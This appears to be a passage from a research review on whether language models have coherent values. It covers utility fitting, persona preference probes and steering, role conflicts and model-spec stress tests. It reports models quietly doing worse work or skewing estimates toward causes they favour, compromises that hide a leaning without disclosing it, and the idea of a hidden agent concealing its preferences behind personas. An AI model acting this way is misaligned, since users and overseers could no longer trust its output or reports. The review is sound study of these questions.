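Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically reliable trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest pass rates, but 86.1% of its curves had such a trend. Turning reasoning on reduced the number of reliable trends in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models making the same choice at every rung, which is consistent but only weakly tests their values.

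The study included one model with no post-training, the base version of GLM-4.5, and only 10.1% of its curves passed. This low rate may not mean that post-training makes values much more coherent, because the researchers scored this model by the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of by its choices. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so tiny dips that would not appear in a count of choices could make its curves fail.

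The results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are reproducing real disagreements in their training data. Training on rival norms could well have this effect, but the study had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Testing the idea would require many more ladders on contested subjects.

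### Whether models act on their rankings

If a utility function describes a model's preferences, the model might work harder when good work leads to an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that it was in a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

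| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no measurable difference. The models could do better work, since a direct appeal improved it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere.

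That conclusion is right about these rankings, but values affect some other behaviour. Models did worse work for the harmful outcomes in the table, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate a quantity and told them that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The models' values biased their estimates. In this task, a model can get the better result by changing a number, whereas in the competition it has to write a better essay. The two causes also differed more sharply than, say, saving people of one nationality and saving people of another. Models may act on broad judgements of good and bad without acting on the finer rankings that a fitted utility function describes.

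### One direction for several characters' preferences

A ranking fitted to a chat model's choices describes its default persona, the Assistant. Other personas may rank the same options differently. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gemma 3 27B's personas represent their preferences in the same way internally.

They first had the Assistant choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it reads the task. The weights define a direction in that activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities.

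Next they prompted the model to play six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and an evil character who enjoys suffering. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so each tended slightly to dislike what the other liked. Yet when the model was playing the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated with its choices at +0.243. If the probe had only learned to recognise tasks that the Assistant likes, that correlation should have been about −0.146 too. For every combination of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their utilities would suggest.

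A second test compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same subjects. When the model acted as the Assistant, its activity gave harmful tasks scores that were 4.52 lower on average than those of harmless ones. When it acted as the evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a separate network that only encodes the meaning of text. That network read the same conversations, including the description of the evil persona, but its probe still scored the harmful tasks lower. The words of the conversation alone therefore cannot easily explain the reversal.

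The direction also controls which task the model chooses. The researchers added it to the model's activity on the words describing one task and subtracted it on the words describing the other. Depending on which task they added it to, the six personas tested chose a given task about 5% or about 95% of the time. This method could make even the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model obey its persona prompt. Obedience would have made the evil persona choose harmful tasks.

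These results suggest that the personas use some of the same internal mechanisms for valuing things but value different things. In the meat example, one character would approve of "permitted" and another of "forbidden", but the network would represent approval along the same direction for both. It would then need only one way of turning approval into a choice, which saves capacity. This fits the persona selection model, in which one network can portray many characters. It also means that finding a representation of value inside a network does not show that the network has one set of values.

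Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all the personas, which might exist if a single hidden agent were playing them, but found no clear sign of such a preference. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the persona it was trained on. After the researchers adjusted for both the training persona and the persona being predicted, the remaining pattern resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and resembled two other personas' preferences about as much as the Assistant's. This is some evidence against a hidden agent whose preferences show in every persona. It can't rule out an agent that hides its preferences well, or one whose goals have nothing to do with which task it performs.

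The sharing is also far from complete, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The evidence is weaker still for personas created by training. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a probe trained on the Assistant carried over to 11 fine-tuned characters. But in Qwen 3.5 122B, such a probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the utilities of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and the reverse test gave +0.05. Steering along the direction did not work in this model either.

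Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent different characters' preferences in the same space, while a larger one has room to represent them separately. If so, larger models trained on contradictory norms might share less between those norms. The difference could also come from the type of model or the fine-tuning method. Comparing models of different sizes from one family would help separate these explanations.

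### Two roles with equal authority

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) instructed five small and medium-sized models to play two opposed roles at once, using eight pairs of roles. One pair was a deontologist, who judges acts by moral duties, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their effects on everyone's welfare. Another was a buyer and a seller. The prompt gave both roles equal authority and included no rule for settling conflicts between them.

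Each pair of roles came with 20 tasks, 10 leaning towards each role. The design produced about 14,400 answers, which another model sorted by how they handled the conflict.

| How the answer handled the two roles | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Followed one role and dropped the other | 45% |
| Combined the two in a compromise | 30% |
| Kept the two separate | 23% |
| Refused | 2% |

These percentages do not indicate how often contradictory training would produce a compromise. They come from giving the model conflicting instructions, with both roles in the same prompt, while its weights stayed fixed. In training, contradictory examples arrive at different times, often with no label, and each one changes the weights.

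They do show that a compromise can easily hide a preference. Of the answers classed as compromises, 35% were closer to one role's position than to the other's. For the buyer and the seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. Among all the answers for that pair, 48% took the buyer's side outright and 14% took the seller's. Over all eight pairs, the first and second roles won about equally often, so these leanings didn't show up in the overall average.

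When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. But they stated it openly in only 22% of their answers while carrying out a task, so a user who saw just one answer would often have no way to tell that the model had favored one role over the other.

The way the instructions presented the roles strongly affected the form of the answer. Models were more likely to keep the roles separate when the instructions named them separately, and more likely to follow just one when the instructions blended their traits into a single description. Changing the format made almost nine times as much difference as paraphrasing within a format. The balance between the roles changed much less, so a model can appear to compromise in one format and follow one role in another while its underlying leaning stays about the same.

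### Specifications with conflicting principles

A model specification sets out how a company wants its models to behave, and developers use it to decide which answers to reward in training. These specifications sometimes contain contradictions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which a specification's principles conflict.

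The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had other models write requests that set one value against another. In one example, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Following that instruction conflicts with giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and each answer was rated from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

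Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. All five broke the specification, or came close to breaking it, on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Sometimes no response could have complied. For example, if a user asks for risky information that also has a legitimate use in research, refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering breaks the safety rules.

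Some of the disagreement came from vague wording rather than outright contradiction. Three models judged whether the answers complied, and any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the resulting course because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it unreliable.

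This evidence is more directly related to training than the experiment with two roles, because specifications influence which answers developers reward. It suggests that conflicting rules don't lead every model to the same compromise. But the five OpenAI models also differed in size, age and training method, so the specification may not be the only reason they disagreed. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on a contradictory specification and another copy on a corrected one.

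Models that disagree with one another may still each be consistent, since each could settle every conflict in favour of one value. Zhang and colleagues found broad tendencies of this kind. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. On other values, such as social equity, models from the same company differed more. These are averages over many requests, so they don't establish that any model has a complete and stable order of priorities.

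Zhang and colleagues found differences between companies' models, but Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities and attributed this to overlapping pretraining data. The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues searched for hard conflicts between respectable values, while the 500 outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used included many on which almost any two models would agree.

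### Could the contexts be part of the values?

If a model says that eating meat is permissible in one context and forbidden in another, someone could still claim that it has a single set of values, which permits meat in situations like the first and forbids it in situations like the second. The same argument works for any behaviour. Even preferences that seem circular fit a ranking if X compared with Y counts as a different option from X compared with Z.

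The objection is valid, but it makes the claim of a single value system empty. If a description can treat every situation as a special case, it will fit even a model that answers at random. Ajayi and colleagues make a similar point about utility functions, which philosophers have long said are easy to fit after the fact. They think the real test is whether the values extend to new cases.

The difference is clear from how much a description has to contain. Suppose a model answers ten moral questions in each of ten contexts, giving 100 verdicts.

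| Description of the model's values | Numbers it needs | What it predicts in an eleventh context |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on each question, whatever the context | 10 | The same ten verdicts |
| A starting view on each question and a general leaning for each context | 20 | All ten verdicts, once a few answers reveal the new leaning |
| A separate verdict for each question in each context | 100 | Nothing |

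The third description always fits, so a good fit is no evidence for it, but either of the first two could be false. The second is like the toy model with weights b and w. If this description predicted most of a model's answers in new contexts, it would be fair to say the model had one system of context-dependent values. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* pass a test of this kind for choices between outcomes in a fixed format, because a few numbers predict many choices. It is unclear how well they predict choices in other formats and situations.

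In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in which they told models to answer as a particular kind of person. They measured how 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, changed the answers of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and how training strengthened or weakened each effect. In two of seven model families, the pattern reliably improved predictions on new questions. But when they reworded the prompts, learning a new pattern gave better predictions than rescaling the old one in all six families tested. The old pattern often remained useful when they changed only the examples in the prompt or the country where the situation was set. A pattern in how a model's answers depend on context can therefore be regular enough to predict answers under one wording but not under another.

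However, a model's answers can be predictable and still be inconsistent. If a model always agrees with the user about meat, that one short rule predicts its answers even in untested contexts. But the rule concerns users, not meat or animals, so the model's verdicts contradict each other when users disagree.

Researchers could find out which kind of rule a model follows by separately varying the user's apparent opinion and the facts about how the animals live and die. A model whose verdicts change only with the user's opinion has no settled view on meat, even if a single rule predicts its answers well.
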